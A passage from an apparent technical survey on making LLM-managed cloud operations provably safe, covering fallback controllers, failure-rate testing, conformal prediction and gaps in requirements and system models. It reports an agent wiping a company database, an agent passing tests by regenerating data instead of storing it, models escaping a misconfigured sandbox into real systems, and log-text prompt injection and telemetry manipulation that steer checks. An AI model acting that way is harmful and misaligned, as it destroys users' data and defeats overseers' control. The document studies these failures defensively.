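| 0.1 points per second | 240 seconds |
| 0.2 points per second | 90 seconds |
| 0.4 points per second | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 points per second | None |

At 0.4 points per second, the planner in the KIT experiments would usually have answered in time, but the agent wouldn't have. The guarantee doesn't depend on typical answer times. The switching rule uses the clock and the memory readings, so a slow language model only makes the fallback controller act more often.

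The switching rule must also account for how long the repair takes. Suppose the answer arrives after 45 seconds, when memory use may be 74%, and the language model proposes to cap the cache size. If this change cannot be interrupted and takes 30 seconds, memory use may reach 80%, so the rule allows it. If it takes 60 seconds, memory use may reach 86%, so the rule forbids it. The system must also not use an answer that arrives after the rollback has begun, because the answer refers to an outdated state and applying it would add a second writer.

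Periodic checks are too slow to catch sudden damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. A check that runs every ten seconds could miss the whole event. The managing system must therefore check the switching condition before each call as well as at fixed intervals.

Complete repairs take much longer than single decisions. On SREGym, where runs were limited to 30 minutes, the mean time to repair a failure ranged from 376 to 1,349 seconds. Diagnosis alone can be faster. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language-model agent with a program that collects evidence and a component, Jev, that chooses among prepared answers. This system passed 76.2% of 105 diagnoses on a smaller version of the benchmark, in a median of 14.6 seconds, but it doesn't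 carry out repairs.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents under time pressure in *SRE-Marathon*. They injected about 60 overlapping faults per run, each lasting four to twelve minutes, and called the agent every 120 seconds with a limit of 110 seconds per call. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended. In one success, an agent rolled back a faulty checkout service three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In another run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried three other changes first. Its rollback came two minutes before the fault ended, too late to take effect.

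### Choosing the fallback controller

A simple controller isn't necessarily safe. Tian and colleagues also tested a rule-based program without a language model, of the kind a company might choose as its fallback. Customers experienced 11% more errors and delays with it than when nobody intervened. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and language model also did worse than no action. Engineers still have to verify a simple fallback controller, although its simplicity makes this easier.

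A Simplex design's guarantee can't be stronger than that of its fallback controller. In the first section's table, a rollback causes an outage in 1 of 200 cases, so a design that falls back to rollback has at least that risk of an outage each time it switches. For some incidents, such as a corrupted database, the best fallback may be to stop accepting orders and call an engineer.

The language model also must not disable the fallback controller through ordinary maintenance. If the language model deletes old program versions to free disk space, checkout keeps working, but the fallback controller can no longer roll back to version 41. The switching rule can block the deletion only if the system model records which versions are still available.

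## Statistical guarantees about the language model's choices

The safeguards described so far limit the damage a bad choice can do. They don't show whether the language model chooses well among the actions they allow, for example whether a rollback is the right fix for the slow checkout. Where no program can check this beforehand, the shop has to observe many choices and infer how often the language model will choose badly.

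### Testing without a failure

Suppose the shop tests its language model on n independent incidents and sees no bad choice. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A higher failure rate would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the shop can rule it out with 95% confidence.

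| Independent trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 47,000 trials to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

Modest requirements take few trials to test. In the earlier example of a controller that sometimes patches the checkout instead of rolling back, the 0.99 requirement held as long as the controller patched in at most about 33% of incidents. Eight trials in which the language model always chose the rollback would be enough to show this, because they lower the upper bound on the patching rate to 31%.

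The formula requires independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that invoices from one supplier's template don't count as separate trials, and neither do 100 incidents caused by one leaking cache. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the zero or near-zero failure rates that AI developers publish. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task. A 0% failure rate reported without the number of trials may have been rounded down from a small number of failures.

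Trials under human supervision are also easy to misread. A company might let its agent drain nodes without approval after ten approved drains in a row. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that this clean record is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent, if the reviewer was rejecting the bad proposals. The company should therefore record each proposal before anyone corrects it. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate the effect of correction with a 2023 study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a checker had returned the errors for revision, 88 were valid, but that result reflects the language model and the checker together.

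Engineers must also decide in advance when to stop testing, because if they restart the count after every failure, even a bad language model will eventually produce a long series of tests without a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible method, which computes a running upper bound on the probability of a failure that testing hasn't revealed yet. With high probability, the true value stays below this bound throughout the test, so engineers can check the bound as often as they like and stop once it is low enough.

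### From single choices to whole runs

An agent that makes each choice correctly with a probability of 99% completes 50 independent steps without an error with a probability of

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

For a whole run to succeed with 99% probability, the language model can fail in only about 1 in 5,000 steps. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 steps without a failure.

The steps of a real run are rarely independent. A wrong diagnosis can spoil every later step, and a later measurement can reveal an earlier mistake. The shop can avoid this problem by testing complete runs. If 299 runs of 50 steps all succeed, the failure rate per run is below 1% at 95% confidence. This takes about as many steps as the other test but doesn't assume that the steps within a run are independent.

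Small failure rates also add up over long periods of operation. After 598 trials without a failure, an action's failure rate may still be 0.5%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at this rate, 1,000 unattended actions lead to five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft controls need far lower failure rates. In 1993, two papers showed that testing can't establish them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

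Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend had continued to the target, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

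t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is thus only an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, an observer must first see 10⁹ failure-free hours or start with strong confidence in the program from other evidence. The targets are reasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such rates.

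Neither argument depends on how the program works inside, so both apply to language models. But the shop needs less testing than a flight controller, because it doesn't have to be as reliable and makes far fewer decisions, whereas a flight controller may make ten per second. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time would fall from more than a million years to 1.3 years for a system with one input per day, if each test took a tenth of a second.

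The repair agents in STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds per problem. At that speed, 30,000 tests would take about 282 days on one test cluster or three days on 100 clusters. Finding 30,000 different incidents that resemble future ones is harder. An organization with one real incident a day would need 82 years to collect them. It can inject artificial faults instead, but the bound then holds only for incidents like the artificial ones.

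### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction helps the managing system decide when to trust the language model's choice, which an average failure rate can't do. It uses past cases to turn the model's uncertain answer into a set of plausible actions. If the set contains only one action, the managing system carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The shop could apply the method as follows:

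1. It collects 99 past incidents for which engineers have established the correct action.
2. For each one, the language model assigns probabilities to the four actions: roll back, patch, restart and scale.
3. The score of an incident is 1 minus the probability of the correct action. A high score means that the language model considered the correct action unlikely.
4. The shop sorts the scores. For a target of 95%, it takes the score in position ⌈(99 + 1) · 0.95⌉ = 95, counting from the lowest. Suppose this score is 0.70.
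5. In a new incident, the set contains every action whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every action with a probability of at least 0.30.

Three new incidents might look like this:

| Roll back | Patch | Restart | Scale | Set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Roll back | The managing system rolls back |
| 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Roll back, patch | A person chooses between the two |
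| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Empty | A person investigates |

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct action with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is called coverage. The proof assumes that the new incident and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of occurrence is equally likely. The new incident's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. For at least 95 of these ranks, the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the correct action is in the set.

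The proof does not require the language model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the threshold adjusts, the sets become larger, and people have more work. The method needs at least 19 past incidents for a 95% target and at least 9,999 for a 99.99% target. With fewer, the set has to contain every action.

### What coverage leaves open

Coverage is measured over all incidents, so more than 5% of the unattended actions can be wrong even when coverage is 95%. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents produce a set with one action, which the system takes unattended, and that the correct action is missing from five of the 100 sets. If all five are among the 60, about 8% of the unattended actions are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the accepted answers directly. When the set contains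 several actions, the outcome also depends on the person who chooses. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates agents for companies, calculates a confidence bound only for the automatically accepted cases and assumes a success rate for human review.

The guarantee is also an average over all incidents. If coverage is 99% for 95 out of 100 incidents and 20% for the other five, the average is still 95%. Those five could be the database failures, where a wrong action does the most damage. The shop could calibrate database failures separately, but it would need enough past examples of them. The 95% is also an average over the samples of past incidents the shop might have drawn. With a sample of 99 incidents, the coverage of the resulting threshold will typically differ from the target by about two percentage points.

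If conditions change, the incidents may no longer be exchangeable. A new checkout design can produce unfamiliar faults, and an updated language model needs a new calibration. A variant called online conformal prediction updates the threshold as new cases arrive. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) uses it while training an agent, and guarantees the target coverage only in the long run. To update the threshold during operation, the shop would need to keep finding out the correct answers. As Samani and Atkeson note, a system that stops checking an apparently reliable language model won't detect it if the model's answers get worse, so the shop should keep checking a random sample.

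Hostile or misleading text is worse than ordinary change because someone can choose it to defeat the threshold. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when language models' input showed other participants agreeing on a wrong answer. An attacker who can write to the shop's logs could mislead the model in a similar way.

### Robots and debates that ask for help

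KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, applied this method to decisions made by language models. When a person gives an ambiguous instruction, the language model proposes several next actions and scores them. If more than one passes the calibrated threshold, the robot asks the person which one they meant.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that improving the calibration of single steps doesn't calibrate the whole run. Robot planners in KnowNo's tradition therefore give each past mission one score, based on the step at which the language model gave the correct action its lowest probability. The probability that the set contains the correct action at every step of a new mission is then at least 95%. This method lowers the threshold, so the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions.

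Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of questions by training the language model for this use. Their training penalises answers for which the set contains a wrong action alongside the correct one. They tested a language model of 1 billion parameters in a grid world, where a robot had to find objects, pick them up and put them next to others. The calibration used 400 missions. These are the results at three coverage targets, compared with ordinary training:

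| Coverage target | Steps with a question: ordinary → new training | Missions without any question: ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 76.3% → 92.2% |
| 95% | 12.7% → 9.7% | 41.2% → 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% → 13.3% | 37.8% → 38.3% |

At the 95% target, 98.7% of missions succeeded with either training. The untrained language model achieved 100%, but only because it asked for help at every step, so a person made all the decisions. A further test used 80 missions with new objects and a smaller grid, without recalibration. The success rate was still 98.1%, although the theoretical guarantee no longer applied. The new training helps less at strict targets, and operators of critical services would probably want targets above 96%.

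Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied conformal prediction to three language models that debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. They averaged the models' stated probabilities and calculated a threshold for each subject and round. With a 95% coverage target, measured coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%.

Automation varied much more. If the system acted as soon as a set contained only one answer, it handled 98.2% of mathematics questions itself but passed 93.8% of law questions to a person. The coverage guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't apply to this way of stopping. Simple rules that passed a question to a person whenever the highest probability was too low caught nearly as many wrong agreements as conformal prediction did. The main practical benefits of conformal prediction were therefore the coverage guarantee and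 a short list of candidates for the person to consider.

### Deciding whether to repair at all

In July 2026, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, applied a related idea to operations. Their system can carry out one of 12 repairs, wait for more evidence, do nothing, or escalate to an engineer. It estimates three risks for every proposed repair:

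- **Blast radius:** the share of services whose health the repair is likely to disturb.
- **Irreversibility:** the probability that an undo fails or takes too long.
- **Uncertainty:** the disagreement among five separately trained predictors of the outcome.

The system rejects a repair if any of the three exceeds its own limit. A single score would hide differences between repairs. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to undo.

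In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard instructions called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's open connections instead, and the incident ended after 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues injected 11 types of fault into a ticket-booking application with 41 services. A false remediation is a repair that fails or makes the incident worse:

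| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation rate | Escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions for each fault | 76.1% | 0.183 | 0% |
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 0.214 | 0% |
| Full system without the three risk limits | 73.1% | 0.201 | 3.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The full system nearly halved the false remediation rate of the ungated language model, but it handed more than a third of decisions to people. Incidents that people resolved after an escalation also count as successes. The false remediation rate seems to cover all decisions, including escalations. If so, at least 18% of the repairs the system carried out were false (0.112 / 0.635), compared with 21% for the ungated model, and most of the improvement came from leaving decisions to people. Still, other methods tuned to escalate about equally often had higher false remediation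 rates, so the system seems to be good at choosing which cases to hand over.

The operator sets a budget for false remediation, which was 0.10 here. Dai and colleagues derive the following bound for the rate in operation:

false remediation rate ≤ budget + ξ + ζ

Here ξ is the largest error in the learned values of actions, and ζ is the statistical error from estimating the rate from old logs. The paper calls this an argument about behaviour and "not a formal guarantee". The argument assumes that the logs contain every combination of situation and action that will occur in operation, which nobody can verify. If no engineer ever restarted the database during a migration, the logs contain no record of what such a restart does, and ξ could be large because of that case.

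The measured rate of 0.112 exceeded the budget of 0.10, although the test conditions were favourable. A simulated operator produced the logs and chose actions at random a quarter of the time, so rare actions appeared more often than they would in a real company's records. Each action also ran in an isolated copy that the researchers reset afterwards. With a budget of 0.05, the system escalated 48.2% of decisions, and the rate fell only to 0.078.

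The system also escalates less when the engineers on call are busy. At 80% load, it escalated only 2.8% of decisions. This keeps engineers free for unclear cases, but they check fewer decisions when several services fail at once.

### Why a majority can be wrong together

If one language model is too unreliable, the shop could ask three and follow the majority. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of incidents. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong with a probability of

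3 · 0.1² − 2 · 0.1³ = 0.028

But some incidents are harder than others. Suppose that 10% of incidents contain a misleading log line, which makes each language model wrong 82% of the time, and that each is wrong 2% of the time in the rest. Each language model is still wrong in 10% of all incidents. The majority is wrong in 91.4% of the misleading incidents and 0.1% of the others, or about 9.3% overall. The vote is hardly more accurate than a single language model, although the errors are independent within each group of incidents. If errors always occurred in pairs, the majority would be wrong 15% of the time, more often than a single language model.

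Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for ordinary programs. When one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Language models can also influence each other. In the debates in *From Debate to Decision*, 23.9% of the questions on which the language models initially disagreed ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. At the 95% target, the conformal sets contained more than one answer in 81.9% of all cases of wrong agreement, but also in 31.9% of the cases of correct agreement, where the caution was unnecessary.

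Layered checks have the same problem. Suppose the shop's language model proposes a harmful action in 2% of incidents, and a second language model that acts as judge misses 5% of harmful actions in a general test. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.1%. But if half of the harmful proposals come from misleading log lines that the judge also reads, and it misses 90% of those, its miss rate is

0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.475

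The risk is then 0.95%, more than nine times the first estimate. In the 2023 block-stacking study, GPT-4 also judged plans it had written itself, and it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

Testing may take too long to reveal the dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. If joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show none, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

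Without evidence about how the layers' errors depend on each other, the shop can only say that several blocking layers together have a miss rate no higher than that of the best layer. To claim more, it has to test the whole chain on the harmful actions that its own language model proposes. If one layer provably stops every violation of a rule, the shop doesn't need this test for that rule, because the combined miss rate is zero whether or not the other layers' errors are independent.

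## Errors a proof cannot catch: requirements, system models and observations

A layer that provably stops every violation of a rule can't protect the shop if the rule is wrong. The proof also assumes that the system model is correct. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use "requirement gap" for the difference between the written requirements and what people want, and "model gap" for the difference between the system model and the real world. Self-managing software also chooses each action from its observations, the measurements and log text it receives, which may be false or out of date.

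### Translating requirements into formulas

Few operators can write temporal logic, so many companies will have a language model translate their rules into it. The resulting formulas can be syntactically correct but still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck in their review. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of this figure as "Very Low", the bottom of a four-level scale, meaning the true value is likely to be substantially different. When they repeated their literature search in September 2026, they found only 13 of their 38 studies, along with ten older papers they had missed that seemed to meet their criteria.

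The figure goes back to *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024), which tested how well GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2 translate English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, and a planning program then searches for actions that reach the goal. The language models received an English description of a problem and the rules of one of three toy worlds, such as stacking blocks. A program then checked whether the translation described the same problem as the correct version, ignoring differences in names.

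Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The largest Gemma model had the best result, 34.2%, after additional training. Many of the errors were less serious than these low percentages make them look. The language models often declared types of object in toy worlds that had no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

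Newer language models have nearly solved these toy problems. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. On problems with durations and quantities, 93% to 100% of the models' translations passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version exactly. Some of the others may be correct, since a problem can have several valid descriptions.

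Informal wording is also less of an obstacle than it was. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given planning domain, and the language model was supposed to report this. Six language models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote formulas for two to four of the impossible goals. The same error could occur with the shop's rule "customers must not notice a rollback". If the system model has no variable for what customers notice, a language model might write a limit on response time instead.

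Temporal logic is even harder. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas and described each in four wordings. Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% of the descriptions correctly and GPT-5.5 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complicated, and Opus translated only 48% correctly when the descriptions were instructions for a particular robot. A program assembled the formulas at random, so many are probably more convoluted than a typical operating rule.

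In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements from real software documents. The best model, GPT 5.2, translated the requirement correctly in 83% of its attempts. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. For example, one rule lets only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

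### A formula that forbids nothing

The lowest score in that study, 17%, was for a rule that allows a manual override except under two conditions. The shop has a rule of the same form: "Database restarts are allowed except during a migration." A language model that makes the typical mistake would write

G (¬migration → permitted)

where "permitted" means that the monitor lets restarts through. The shop needs

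G (migration → ¬permitted)

The two formulas look alike, but they disagree in two of the four possible situations:

| Situation | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| No migration, restarts permitted | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No migration, restarts refused | Violated | Satisfied |
| Migration, restarts permitted | Satisfied | Violated |
| Migration, restarts refused | Satisfied | Satisfied |

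The first formula restricts the monitor only when no migration is running, because during a migration its left side is false and the implication is true whatever the monitor does. A monitor that permits every restart therefore satisfies the formula in every state, and a model checker would correctly report that the proof succeeded. The agent could then restart the database during a migration.

Engineers have two established ways to look for such mistakes. One is clause-by-clause review, which Newcomb and Ochoa describe for the tool nl2spec. The language model lists which part of the sentence became which part of the formula, and the engineer can then correct one part without rewriting the rest. This works well for finding omissions, because a clause left out of the formula has no entry in the list.

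The other way is back-translation. In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program uses fixed grammatical rules to turn the formula back into English, and the user must confirm the resulting sentence before the system uses the formula. A language model may add an explanation, but the user confirms only the program's sentence. For the faulty formula above, that sentence would be roughly "Always, if no migration is running, restarts are permitted." A busy engineer might well confirm it, because it is true and resembles the original rule.

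Reading the formula directly is no safer. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers in formal methods and robotics misread temporal logic in much the same ways as learners. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that such formulas are not naturally easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how well they understand them.

Asking engineers about concrete situations is probably better. An engineer who sees the third row of the table ("A migration is running and the monitor permits a restart. Is this acceptable?") is very unlikely to answer incorrectly. Krentsel and colleagues recommend constructing cases in which plausible readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour. The shop could have the language model translate each rule several times and use a solver to find a situation where two versions disagree. But this fails if every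 version contains the same mistake. On the override rule, four of the six language models got all five attempts wrong.

A second language model is not a reliable substitute for the engineer. In Rosa and colleagues' pipeline, a language model compared each translation with the original description. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13. The model had accepted three of the seven wrong translations and rejected eight of the 17 correct ones. This test used GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model would probably do better.

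### Rules nobody wrote

An engineer can check a wrong rule by comparing its formula with the sentence it is meant to express, but a missing rule has neither, so reviewing the existing formulas won't reveal it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a database program. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test. However, because the test data followed a predictable pattern, it regenerated the values on request instead of storing them. The requirements didn't include a rule that a database must keep the data its users give it, because this had seemed too obvious to write down.

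People usually notice rules that are too strict, because these rules block useful work and add to the verifier tax. A missing rule causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Some rules can't be written in advance, because people discover what they want only when they see an example. A company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out the first one. Careful reading doesn't solve this either. SOTERIA's developers still discovered missing rules after hours of manual checking.

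The best remedy is to search for behaviour that satisfies every written rule and is still unacceptable. Language models can help by suggesting requirements that shops usually have, but a person has to decide whether they apply to this shop. Default-deny permissions reduce the damage by blocking actions that nobody thought of, but they don't help when an allowed action has an unexpected effect. If the rules permit rollbacks but don't require that version 41 can read the stored orders, the agent may roll back to it and lose those orders.

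### When the system model is wrong

A proof's guarantee can fail without anyone noticing if one of its assumptions is false. Krentsel and colleagues recount how Claude models worked on hacking exercises in what everyone believed was an isolated environment. It was misconfigured, and in three of 141,006 runs the models reached the internet and got into the production systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A proof that no action could affect anything outside the environment would have been valid under the assumption of isolation, but it would not have applied to the actual environment.

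An assumption about a cluster may become false over time. The shop may have measured that a new checkout pod starts within one step, but a later release may need two. A shield that still uses the old figure will allow the language model to wait too long. The system model can also leave out an effect. A rollback to version 41 restarts every pod with an empty cache, so the database suddenly receives more queries. The checkout's table of actions has only the states "healthy", "slow" and "down" for one service, so it can't show that the same rollback slows the search page.

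Other controllers are a particular problem for self-managing software. According to *Kivi* (2023), which presents a verification tool for Kubernetes, the number of replicas depends on the deployment controller, the autoscaler, the scheduler and the descheduler, as well as events such as machine failures. Each of these controllers may work as intended and still violate a property proved about the managing system.

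The earlier shield for the number of replicas is a good example. With n replicas and a load of L, it allows a change of d replicas if 100·(n + d) ≥ L + 100, which leaves room for the load to rise by 100. Suppose the shop also has an autoscaler that removes a replica whenever the load is below 85% of capacity. Checkout has 5 replicas and a load of 400:

| Event | Replicas in the system model | Replicas in the cluster |
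|---|---|---|
| The language model keeps 5 replicas, and the shield allows it | 5 | 5 |
| The autoscaler finds 80% of capacity in use and removes a replica | 5 | 4 |
| The load rises to 500 | 5 (capacity 500) | 4 (capacity 400) |

Checkout now fails to serve 100 requests per second, although the load rose no faster than assumed and the language model chose a safe action. The proof is still valid for the system model, where the next number of replicas is n + d. In the cluster, it is n + d + c, where c is the change that other controllers make.

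Engineers can add c to the system model, but the model may then have no safe states. This happens if the load has no maximum and the autoscaler might remove a replica at every step, because the managing system can add only one per step and so cannot guarantee enough replicas as the load rises. It is simpler to let only one controller set the number of replicas, for instance by switching off the autoscaler for checkout.

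*Kivi* looks for such conflicts before deployment. It models each controller and each type of event as a process, and uses the model checker SPIN to check every order in which the processes can act. The model covers the controllers' main logic, not the Kubernetes source code, so *Kivi* can miss conflicts caused by details of the code. The number of possible states also becomes a problem in large clusters, which may have thousands of pods.

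### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most general remedy is for the managing system to record what the system model predicts for each action and compare it with what happens. In the example, the system model predicts 5 replicas. When the cluster reports 4, the managing system immediately detects that the system model is wrong, perhaps before the load rises and customers notice. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring every important assumption that can be observed in this way, with a fixed response to each alarm, such as switching to the fallback controller.

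The check takes much longer for probabilities. Suppose a rollback now causes an outage in 2% of cases instead of the assumed 0.5%. The chance of seeing no outage in 50 rollbacks is still about 36% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). A single outage would be weak evidence of a change, because even at the old rate the chance of at least one was 22%. A team that rolls back once a week could use the wrong number for years.

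The comparison also covers only what the shop measures. If no one records the speed of the search page, the comparison cannot reveal a wrong prediction about the rollback's effect on it. Monitors that engineers derive from the system model miss whatever the model omits, so Krentsel and colleagues advise adding measurements from an independent source. For the shop, this could be a program outside the cluster that places a test order every minute.

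### Missing and outdated measurements

Even a perfect system model gives the wrong answer if the managing system has incorrect data about the current state. Suppose the shield has a load reading of 400 and the next readings fail to arrive. If it keeps using the old value, it will allow 5 replicas at every step. The load can rise to 600 within two steps, but checkout can serve only 500 with 5 replicas.

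The shield can avoid this if every reading has a timestamp. When a reading is k steps old, the load may already have risen by 100·k, so an action is safe only if

100·(n + d) ≥ L + 100·(k + 1)

With 5 replicas and a reading of 400 that is one step old, the only safe action is to add a replica. If the managing system adds one at every step without a new reading, the guarantee still holds, but the shop may pay for servers it doesn't need, and eventually the cluster runs out of room.

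Missing data can also make a system look healthy. If the program that counts errors crashes, a dashboard may show zero errors. A measure based on the number of alerts, such as the severity in STRATUS, would then improve although nothing has been repaired. The managing system should therefore treat "no data" as a separate value and assume the worst state that fits the remaining evidence. If the whole monitoring service fails, however, every state fits the evidence, and the managing system can only switch to a fallback that is safe in all of them, if one exists.

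### Log text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in how it computes the next token guarantees that it will treat a log line only as evidence. If a log contains a customer's delivery note phrased as a command, the model may follow the command.

False text can influence which action the language model proposes, but a shield still allows only safe ones. The shield itself relies on measurements, so a false load reading can make it allow an unsafe action. Anyone who can manipulate the telemetry may therefore be able to steer the managing system into a harmful action that passes every check.

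To authenticate measurements, each source signs its readings, and the checker rejects any reading with an invalid signature or an old timestamp. A valid signature shows where a reading came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but the reading can still be wrong, because a faulty sensor signs its wrong values too. An authentic log can also contain misleading text from a customer.

For text, the shop can separate data from instructions. One language model without tools reads the logs and must answer with a label from a short list, such as "memory leak", "network fault" or "unknown". The language model that chooses the repair sees only the label, so a command hidden in a log can't reach it. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the answer is on the list, but the hidden text may still cause the first model to choose the wrong label. A short list also discards useful details, such as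 the line about caching in the release notes. A longer list keeps more of them but gives an attacker more labels to choose from.

### Can anyone show that nothing is missing?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that neither the requirement gap nor the model gap can generally be certified as closed in an open, changing world. A proof can close only what they call the evaluation gap, by showing that the software satisfies the written requirements in every case the system model allows.

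To certify the requirements, someone would have to show that they permit exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept. This would mean judging every relevant case, including cases nobody has imagined. A program that learns from people's past judgements doesn't avoid the problem, because it could match all of those judgements and still differ from what people would decide in the next case.

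They also argue that reasoning within the system model can't show whether it omits anything important. If engineers add a missing detail, the same problem applies to the larger system model. Engineers could test in the real world instead, but many conditions are too rare or too dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet.

Bounded problems are an exception to this argument. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and the requirement is that the output equals (x + y) mod 256. Both gaps can be closed for this property, but not for the circuit's speed or power consumption.

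The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is partly true by definition. Krentsel and colleagues count any written statement of what people want as part of the requirements, and any description of the world as part of the system model, so no document could ever prove that a gap is closed. Their examples show that the gaps have caused real failures, but the paper doesn't measure how large the gaps usually are. An organization can accept a gap it can't prove is closed if the gap is small enough.

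How much a guarantee assumes depends heavily on the property. A guarantee that "checkout stays up with probability 0.99" relies on failure rates, start-up times, other controllers and correct measurements, all of which can change. A guarantee that "the agent never deletes the orders database" relies on far less. If the agent's only route to the database is a gateway that can't delete anything, the load, the autoscaler and the outage rates don't matter. The shop still has to check that the agent has no other password, that it can't remove the disk that stores the database, and that "delete" also covers overwriting every order with blanks, but an engineer can review this short list in an afternoon. By choosing narrow properties and narrow permissions, the shop can bring parts of its software closer to the 8-bit adder.

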